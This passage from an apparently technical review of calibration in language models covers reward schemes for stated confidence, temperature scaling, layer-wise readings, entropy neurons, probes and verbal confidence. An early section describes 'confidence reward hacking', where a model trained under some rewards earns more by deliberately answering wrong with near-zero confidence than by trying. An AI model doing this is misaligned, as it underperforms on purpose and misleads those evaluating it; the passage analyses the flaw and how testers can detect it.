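| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 0.30 |
| Brier only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.09 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus log | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −0.31 |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0.05 |

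Under all these schemes, a model earns about 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0. Wherever the last column is negative, the model earns more by giving such an answer than by trying to answer correctly. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

This cannot happen if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. When the stated confidence equals $p$, the expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$, so better answers earn more under this condition. In a proper scheme, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows, so only the lowest confidence needs checking. With $k$ times the Brier reward, $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so $k$ can be at most 1. The log reward fails the condition at any weight because $\ln c$ has no lower limit as $c$ approaches 0.

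Tan and colleagues trained models on two large mathematics datasets and on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about several supplied passages. They also made a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random. Some questions then require knowledge missing from the remaining passages, so a model's chance of success varies more from question to question. They found hacking on some questions under schemes that permit it, while the other schemes resisted it.

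ECE alone would miss this problem, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. Such an answer may even improve AUROC. The tester should therefore compare the calibrated model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness, especially on questions where the calibrated model states very low confidence.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence among proper rewards

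A proper reward has its highest expected value when the stated confidence equals the true probability, but training rarely reaches that point exactly, so it matters how much reward the model loses by erring in each direction. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.7. Under the RLCR reward, a stated confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and 0.5 by only 0.047, so a model that can't estimate its chances precisely does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues also constructed schemes that penalise underconfidence more. In their experiments, the trained models tended to differ from one another in the expected directions.

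A quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed helps explain the difference between these rewards. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold $t$. At $t = 0.75$, for example, the penalty is 3 points. Stating a confidence of 0.8 can be read as deciding to answer in every quiz with a threshold below 0.8 and to abstain in the rest.

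Averaging the scores over all thresholds with equal weight gives exactly the Brier-log hybrid. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$ instead gives the RLCR reward, which puts less emphasis on high thresholds, where confident errors are penalized most. Developers could therefore choose a reward according to how cautious they want the system to be when its confidence is wrong.

### When the model states its confidence

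If a model states its confidence before reasoning, that confidence should match its success rate over all the ways its reasoning might go. If it states its confidence after reasoning, that confidence should match the chance that the answer it reached is right.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 60% of its attempts. Half the attempts end in reasoning that looks sound, and these are right 90% of the time. The other half look doubtful and are right 30% of the time. A confidence of 0.6 before every attempt is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and so are confidences of 0.9 for the sound-looking attempts and 0.3 for the doubtful ones after the reasoning. But the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 before the reasoning to 0.15 after it. To find out whether reasoning improves the confidence, a tester should therefore compare Brier scores and AUROC as well as ECE, measuring each before and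 after the reasoning on the same attempts.

A calibration reward also applies only to the confidence figure the model writes. Like a reward for correctness, the RLCR reward still favours giving the single best answer every time. Training could therefore produce a model that correctly writes "60%" beside an answer it gives in all 50 samples, which is a semantic confidence of 1.

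## Testing the output layer

The output layer turns the final hidden state into logits. It has no calibration of its own, because the same weights can give well-calibrated probabilities for one set of hidden states and badly calibrated ones for another. Testers therefore change the layer or its input, keep the rest of the model fixed, and measure how calibration changes.

### Fitting one temperature

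The simplest change is to divide all the logits by one temperature $T$. The tester takes questions with known answers, finds the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss, and then measures calibration on other questions. With two options, dividing the logits by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At $T = 2$, the odds fall to $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.36$ to 1, which is a probability of 0.81.

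Suppose a model's answers are right 81% of the time when it assigns them a probability of 0.95, and 67% of the time when it assigns them 0.80. A temperature of 2 lowers 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.80 to 0.67, so it calibrates both groups. The model's logits were all too large by the same factor. If the answers at 0.80 were instead right 80% of the time, a temperature of 2 would still calibrate the first group but would make the second underconfident by 0.13, so the best single temperature would be a compromise between the two.

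The fit guarantees only that the average entropy of the scaled probabilities equals the average log loss, the same equality that Zucchet and Linderman derived for pretraining. Overconfidence on law questions could still cancel underconfidence on chemistry questions, so it helps to fit a separate temperature for each task. Uniform sharpness explains most of the error if the temperatures are close together, but not if the temperature is 3 for law and 1.2 for chemistry.

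Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but using a temperature of 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed the problem on several tasks. They describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

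The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests when that would happen. Reward training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a common factor. This acts like a lower temperature only if the reward rises in proportion to the reference model's log probability for the answer. If the reward favours an answer with low probability under the reference model, the order of the answers can change, and adjusting the temperature cannot restore it.

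Raising the temperature may also leave a model's wording just as confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested models at the maximum temperature and found that they still produced more expressions of certainty than of doubt.

### Using the base model in place of answers

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) do without the answers by choosing the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

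This goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the chat model gives B a probability of 0.9. No temperature can make the chat model prefer A, so the closest match is 50/50, which requires an infinite temperature. Many such questions push the fitted temperature too high. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but it can fail with four, because the base model may prefer an answer that is a close second for the chat model, and a finite temperature then fits best. To avoid the problem, they fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

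These are the ECEs on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects:

| Chat model | No scaling | Temperature from the base model | Temperature from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method without answers did about as well as the one with answers, probably because MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject, too few for a reliable fit. The test set has about 250 per subject, so the noise floor could be as high as 0.06, and much of the remaining error may be chance. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the table doesn't show whether one temperature would work for all of MMLU.

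A second experiment is more informative about training. It uses MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, to test three checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI released after successive training stages. The table cells give the scores before and after scaling.

| Training so far | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
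| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO added 0.10 to the ECE, and temperature scaling removed nearly all of that increase. After scaling, the Brier scores before and after DPO are also almost identical. On these questions, DPO therefore seems to have made the probabilities sharper without making them much better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed very little.

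The method also works with a base model from another company. Using Gemma 3 12B's probabilities lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070, and using two smaller base models lowered it to about 0.08.

The theory behind this method is weaker than its results. Luo and colleagues trust the base model's confidence on questions where the two models agree, but agreement is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a base model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, and the chat model is right on 85% of them. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 97.5% of the time. Real models share many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still above 70%. The fitted temperature is therefore too high for these questions. The tester also applies it to questions where the models disagree.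 The chat model is right less often on those, so they need a higher temperature, and the two errors may partly cancel.

### Moving a temperature to another task

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested whether a temperature still works on a different kind of data. They fitted it either on Alpaca, the set of general instructions, or on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. They also propose a training method called CALM, which appears in the last column. These are the ECEs on the multiple-choice test:

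| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions | CALM, trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

On similar questions, one temperature removed most of the error in Llama and Mistral and about half of it in Vicuna and Olmo 2. The temperature from Alpaca made Llama and Vicuna worse than without scaling. The right amount of scaling therefore differed between the two kinds of data, except in Olmo 2, where both temperatures worked about equally well.

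Alpaca's responses are ordinary text, but the test measures the probability of an answer letter, so the failure could come from the change of format as much as from the change of subject. Fitting a temperature on history questions and testing it on physics questions, both with lettered options, would show whether a change of subject alone causes the failure.

CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift, and adjusts these while fine-tuning the model. One part of the training lowers log loss on labelled examples, and the other sets the scales and shifts to raise entropy on held-out inputs. Higher entropy isn't the same as better calibration, since a model that always gives equal probabilities has the highest entropy. The log loss therefore has to keep entropy from rising too far.

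CALM transferred from Alpaca better than a single temperature on three of the four models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Its results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. When the training data resembled the test data, the single temperature gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models. CALM is a poor test of the output layer because it changes weights throughout the network, and therefore the hidden states.

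### More flexible corrections

*LitCab* (2023) leaves the hidden states alone. It trains one linear layer that reads the last hidden state $h$ and adds a correction to each logit. If the original output matrix is $W$ and the new layer's matrix is $A$, the corrected logits are

$$Wh + Ah = (W + A)h,$$

so the method amounts to retraining the output layer on its own. The training examples are correct and incorrect answers, and the loss pushes their confidences apart. Unlike a temperature, this can change which token has the highest probability, so the tester has to measure accuracy again.

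Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, instead predict a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF can shift calibration by different amounts in different places. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports less favourable results on SciQ, a set of science questions. Single and adaptive temperatures both improved calibration moderately or inconsistently, and the adaptive version's log loss rose above 1.0 on every model. Log loss heavily penalises giving a right answer almost no probability, so a few such cases can raise it even when ECE falls.

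When a correction of this kind works on new questions and a single temperature doesn't, the hidden states must contain information about reliability that the original output layer didn't use. If no correction works, the hidden states may lack that information, or the corrections may have had too little training data.

### How concentrated the probabilities can become

A large vocabulary can limit a model's confidence because many unlikely tokens together take up a noticeable share of the probability. If the top logit leads each of the others by $m$, its probability is

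$$\frac{1}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-m}},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a lead of 15, this is 0.99 for 32,000 tokens and 0.93 for 256,000.

Huang and colleagues derive a limit on $m$ in their study of label smoothing. The output matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value. If the hidden state has $D$ entries, none larger in size than $\sigma_h$, its length is at most $\sigma_h\sqrt{D}$. Writing $\rho$ for the product of $\sigma_h$ and the largest singular value, the logit vector has a length of at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$. The most concentrated distribution puts one logit up and all the others equally far down, which gives

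$$m \le \rho\sqrt{\frac{D|V|}{|V|-1}} \approx \rho\sqrt{D}.$$

The model's entropy therefore has a minimum, which rises with vocabulary size and falls with hidden state size. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why label smoothing did little for small Llama models. They argue that these models couldn't become very overconfident, so smoothing had little to correct.

The bound matters only if $\rho$ is small. With a hidden size of 2,048, a maximum lead of 15 requires a $\rho$ of about 0.33. At $\rho = 1$ the lead could reach 45, and the top probability could be practically 1 even with 256,000 tokens. A tester should therefore measure the model's $\rho$ before using the bound to explain a result.

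It also has almost no effect on multiple-choice tests that divide each answer letter's probability by the total for all the answer letters. With four letters, a logit lead of 15 over the others allows a confidence above 0.999999. Small models can therefore be extremely overconfident on such a test, whatever their vocabulary size.

Gemma 2 2B is an awkward case for this explanation. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet after ordinary SFT its ECE on MMLU was about 0.35, far higher than that of the larger Mistral and Llama models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which replaces each logit $z$ with

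$$c\tanh(z/c).$$

The Gemma 2 models soft-cap their output logits with $c = 30$, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Huang and colleagues argue that soft-capping lowers the minimum entropy and so lets a small model become overconfident.

This seems backwards. The slope of the function is never above 1, so it shrinks every difference between logits. Logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, so the lead falls from 10 to 7.8. For any hidden state, soft-capping therefore lowers the top probability. Huang and colleagues themselves note that a temperature above 1 raises the minimum entropy by shrinking the logits, and a cap should do the same.

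Soft-capping may fail to prevent overconfidence without causing it. The cap still lets one logit exceed another by up to 60, which is more than enough for extreme confidence, and training may compensate by producing larger logits before the cap. Label smoothing changed Gemma 2 2B much more than the original Gemma 2B, which has no cap. This is evidence for a stronger effect, but the two models also differ in hidden size and training.

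Researchers could test the cap's effect directly by removing it from the finished Gemma 2 2B and scoring the model again. Accuracy would stay the same because the order of the logits wouldn't change, while confidence could only rise. To find out whether the cap affects what the model learns, they would have to repeat the fine-tuning with and without it.

### Reading probabilities from earlier layers

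A tester can also keep the output layer fixed and give it different hidden states. The logit lens does this by applying the output layer to the hidden state after each layer. Joshi and colleagues used it on Phi-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

On the humanities questions in MMLU, Phi-2's accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until layer 22. It then rose and levelled off at layer 26. ECE rose from layer 25 to layer 28 and fell again by layer 31, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, because the model's answers are already fixed and the last few layers change only its confidence in them.

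They also found a direction in the hidden states along which a small shift lowered ECE without lowering accuracy. They say this only weakly suggests that the model has a dedicated mechanism for calibration. Any shift that lowers confidence will improve an overconfident model's calibration, so the useful comparison is with a fitted temperature.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* looked for the same phase in three chat models that judged whether news articles were real or fake, and found it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3 8B, for instance, finished with 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016 on LUN, one of the three datasets. On GossipCop, which was harder, it finished with 59.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.173.

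The researchers then used versions of the articles in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real news in the style of a tabloid. Llama's average ECE on LUN rose to 0.335, although its output layer had not changed. Across the nine combinations, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35.

In the final figures for Llama on LUN, accuracy fell from 87% to 49% after the rewriting, while average confidence fell only slightly. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.85 before the rewriting and at most 0.82 after. The last layers may have been correcting confidence much as before, but by far too little for articles that the model now misjudged. The figures support this description, which is simpler than the paper's conclusion that the rewriting breaks the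 model's self-correction.

In a separate comparison of tone, neutral and objective rewrites changed ECE by between −0.03 and 0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites, so the difference may partly reflect how that model writes in a sensational style.

### When early readings are not meaningful

Layer-by-layer ECE is easy to misread in layers where the answer hasn't formed yet. In the fake-news study, accuracy was near zero in the early and middle layers, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the most probable token usually wasn't A or B. When accuracy is zero, ECE equals the average confidence in the most probable token, so a low ECE in these layers means only that the probability is spread over many tokens.

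Restricting the reading to the answer letters avoids that problem, but the output layer is still applied to hidden states it wasn't trained on. The tuned lens is meant to fix this. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes it as a small transformation, trained for each layer, that brings the layer's hidden states into line with those the output layer was trained on. If ECE still rises and falls in the last layers under a tuned lens, a mismatch with the output layer is a less likely cause. But the transformation is a trained predictor, so it could hide a real change by correcting the confidence at each layer.

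*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens on five models and 12 datasets to track the probability of each model's final answer across layers. It found largely similar paths for certain and uncertain outputs, so a late correction in average confidence doesn't mean a tester can identify an uncertain answer from how its probability changes across layers.

A middle layer may contain useful information even if it gives a poor reading. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) got their best results from probes on the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

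### Entropy neurons

Each of the thousands of neurons in the last feedforward block adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a small group called entropy neurons. These have large output weights, but their vectors point in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero.

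Some neurons affect confidence through the normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state before the output matrix is applied. Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 4, and a neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, in a direction that has no effect on the logits. The total length grows from 4 to 5. Normalisation brings the total back to its standard length, so the part that affects the logits shrinks to 80% of what it would have been. All the logits shrink by the same proportion, as they would at a temperature of 1.25. A two-way probability of 0.95 becomes 0.91, and the order of the tokens stays the same.

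To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in log loss on 25,600 tokens of text. They did this twice, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding its scale constant. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss was much smaller when the scale was held constant, so most of their effect must pass through the normalisation. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

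They also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies in text, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. Unlike a temperature, these neurons can change how tokens rank by probability.

These experiments show that some parts of a model can adjust its confidence with little effect on which token it chooses. But they measure loss and entropy rather than calibration, and lowering confidence doesn't always improve calibration. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. Anything that lowers confidence has this effect, including a fixed temperature above 1, so the result doesn't show that the neurons respond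 to likely errors.

More relevant evidence comes from repeated text, where entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that a sequence will continue as it did before. This adjustment is at least specific to a context. To check whether it affects calibration, a tester could fix the neurons at their average activations, measure ECE, and then fit one temperature. If the temperature restored the original ECE and Brier score, the neurons would be doing no more for calibration than a constant could. If it didn't, their context-dependent changes would be contributing to calibration.

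### The directions that the output layer amplifies least

Entropy neurons depend on directions that barely move the logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that these directions matter for more than entropy neurons. Singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the hidden state by how much the output matrix amplifies them. Xu took the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least and replaced the hidden state's component in them with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu also made changes of the same length in random directions.

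In all ten base models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the change moved the logits less than the random changes did. But its average effect on the predicted probabilities and the log loss was several times as large as theirs.

This is because measuring the size of a logit change gives every token equal weight, while a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. After "She poured the milk into the", raising the logits of "cup" and "glass" by the same amount doesn't change which is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. Xu found that the leading candidates often differ along these weakly amplified directions. Changes involving the top two tokens accounted for 85% to 99% of the extra effect on the prediction.

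Results for individual documents varied a lot around the average. The total effect on the prediction was larger than that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

Xu held the normalisation scale constant, so this effect is separate from the one Stolfo and colleagues describe. The same region of the hidden state can therefore affect overall sharpness through normalisation and also directly affect the choice between leading tokens.

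Changes in predicted probabilities and log loss do not measure calibration. If an edit makes a model choose "cup" where "glass" was right, the loss rises because the prediction got worse, but the model's confidences might still match its new, lower accuracy. A tester can separate the sources of the extra loss by fitting a temperature before and after the edit. Any extra loss that disappears with the new temperature came from a change in overall sharpness, and the rest came from other changes to the probabilities, such as a different ranking of tokens.

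This matters for compressed models because a common way to shrink a matrix is to drop the directions with the smallest singular values. Xu found that, in every model, removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the output layer's directions this way raised the loss more than removing random directions. Developers who compress the output layer should therefore measure calibration again, even if the logits have barely changed.

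## Testing confidence heads, probes and stated confidence

The output layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Confidence heads, probes, P(True) and stated confidence instead estimate the chance that an answer is right. They don't have to produce the answer, so they can be well calibrated even when the model's token probabilities are not.

### A head that predicts success

Kadavath and colleagues added a second output, or head, to their base models. It reads the hidden state at the end of a question and gives one number, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The head isn't given a proposed answer, so P(IK) has to be compared with the model's success rate on that question.

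To build the training data, they drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "know" and 10 labeled "don't know". Log loss on these copies is lowest at P(IK) = 20/30, or 0.67, so the head learns to predict a success rate even though each label is binary. They trained the whole model along with the head, so the result shows what the model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its hidden states contained before this training.

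The larger heads were very well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training. On other tasks, heads trained only on TriviaQA were often poorly calibrated and mostly underconfident. The table compares training on TriviaQA alone with training on the first four tasks listed, for the 52-billion-parameter model. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

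| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-only head separated easy problems from hard ones very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head also trained on arithmetic. Its ranking of questions carried over to the new task much better than its level of confidence did. On LAMBADA, the trivia-only head gave uniformly low confidence, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

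Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The head trained on more tasks was better calibrated on these problems, but it was overconfident, while the other was mostly underconfident.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, although the training questions had neither. A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about three-quarters of the time by picking at random.

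### Frozen and tuned probes

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained predictors that read a question together with the model's answer. The outcome is whether that particular answer is right. They compared three designs:

- **Frozen probe.** A small neural network reads the last layer's hidden state, and the language model's weights stay fixed.
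- **Probe with LoRA.** The same network trains together with a LoRA adapter, so the hidden states can change to make the prediction easier.
- **LoRA with a question.** The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the adapter trains the model to put the right probability on "yes". This is a trained version of P(True).

They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions. They then tested on MMLU, both as multiple-choice questions and in an open-ended form where the model writes an answer and another language model grades it.

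The probe on frozen hidden states beat the untrained methods on questions with lettered options, but good performance on open-ended answers required changing the hidden states. The ECE figures were calculated after temperature scaling on held-out answers, so they exclude any error that a single temperature can remove.

Tuning can also damage calibration. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. The penalty lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed almost all of the improvement.

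The method doesn't need many labels. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe can predict correctness from the hidden states, those states contain information related to correctness, but the model might not use this information when it answers or states its confidence.

The information may also be shallow. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 50% of law questions. A probe that detects only the subject can output 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for law and be perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

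In one of two checks for this, Kapoor and colleagues trained a classifier on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text. The classifier did about as well as the frozen probe on open-ended MMLU, so the probe's success there is weak evidence that the language model has special knowledge of its own errors.

The other check kept the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones. The predictor could then learn which questions tend to cause errors, but not how an answer relates to its question. This LoRA predictor matched the frozen probe and was clearly worse than the normal LoRA predictor. So the normal LoRA predictor learned something about the answers, as well as recognising hard topics.

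A tuned Mistral 7B even had a higher AUROC for predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were correct than Llama 2 7B had for its own. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's. But they compared two models of roughly equal ability, whereas Mistral 7B is generally the stronger of the two models Kapoor and colleagues compared. A stronger model may recognise a wrong answer because it knows the right one, which would outweigh a small advantage from self-knowledge.

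A tester has to intervene on the hidden state to find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects. If shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the model's answers or stated confidence, that direction affects its behaviour. This doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction, because a large enough shift can disturb many things at once.

### Why probes need testing on new tasks

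A probe may learn signs of correctness that exist only in its training task. Kapoor and colleagues found that a frozen probe trained on multiple-choice questions didn't transfer well to open-ended ones. The LoRA predictor with a question did transfer, and even beat a frozen probe trained on open-ended answers.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason for such failures. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used the result as a direction. They score a new answer by taking the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

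Separate directions fitted on ARC-Challenge's science questions, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value. In Gemma 2 2B they partly aligned. The ARC-Challenge direction worked on related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA.

The contrast used to define the direction also matters. Armstrong and colleagues tried a direction that ran from a question with no answer to the same question with the right answer. It was more consistent across questions than the direction between right and wrong answers, but it mostly detected whether an answer was present. For Gemma, it picked the right ARC-Challenge option 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the right-wrong direction.

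These results concern discrimination. A dot product isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone fits a function that converts the dot product into a probability. That function also needs testing on new tasks, because the same score can correspond to 80% accuracy on one task and 40% on another.

### Accuracy information and written confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares the information about accuracy in a model's hidden states with the confidence the model writes. It tests Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One linear probe predicts the model's success rate over repeated attempts at a question, and another predicts the percentage the model writes when asked how likely it is to answer correctly.

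In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variance in success rates and 85% of the variance in written confidence on test questions. Their weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The paper concludes that the model contains the information it needs but doesn't express it in words.

This is plausible, but the angle between the probes' weight vectors is weaker evidence than it looks. If two features of the hidden state always rise and fall together, one probe could use only the first and the other only the second. Their weight vectors would then be at right angles even though their predictions agreed perfectly. To address this problem, the paper compares ten directions for each quantity instead of one, and the two sets were about as far apart as random ones. Comparing the two probes' predictions on the same questions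 would be more direct.

The paper also reports a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asks only for a confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy align weakly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asks for a solution, the similarity falls as low as −0.63. But that prompt asks for the confidence first, and the researchers took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The change therefore can't come from the model's written reasoning, though it could come from being asked to do both tasks.

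The strongest evidence is that adding a confidence vector to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states raised its average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The confidence direction therefore affects what the model writes. The paper has no matching experiment for the accuracy direction.

The researchers then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the written confidence towards it. These are the ECEs on MATH:

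| Model | Token probability | Written confidence | Written confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement shows that the probe's estimates are good on this dataset. A tester with the weights could report those estimates directly, without steering the text.

The scores also compare confidence with an easier outcome than most tests use. The written confidence is an average over 50 samples, and the outcome is the success rate over 50 separate attempts. A question the model solves half the time adds at least 0.25, on average, to an ordinary Brier score, but it can add zero here. The paper's Brier scores of 0.021 to 0.035 after steering are therefore not comparable with those from other studies.

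### Asking the model to grade an answer

P(True) needs no training and is the probability a model gives to "True" when a tester asks whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base model well calibrated when it judged options from existing tests. When it judged its own answers, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without solved examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so even without them the model could separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct.

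Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. A model is likely to have more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers than a weaker model's, because it gave its own enough probability to generate them. A test that uses only random wrong options will therefore overestimate how well P(True) works on a model's own output.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct improved P(True) on short answers. The benefit was smaller for code and long mathematical solutions.

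### Two studies that disagree about written confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models' written confidence is often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Many of the models were closed, so the researchers estimated those probabilities by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one, which means they compared written confidence with semantic confidence.

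The table gives ECEs for 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. "One guess" means the model wrote an answer and a probability together. "Four guesses" means it wrote four answers with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the answer with the highest probability.

| Model | TriviaQA, samples | TriviaQA, one guess | TriviaQA, four guesses | SciQ, samples | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses |
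|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

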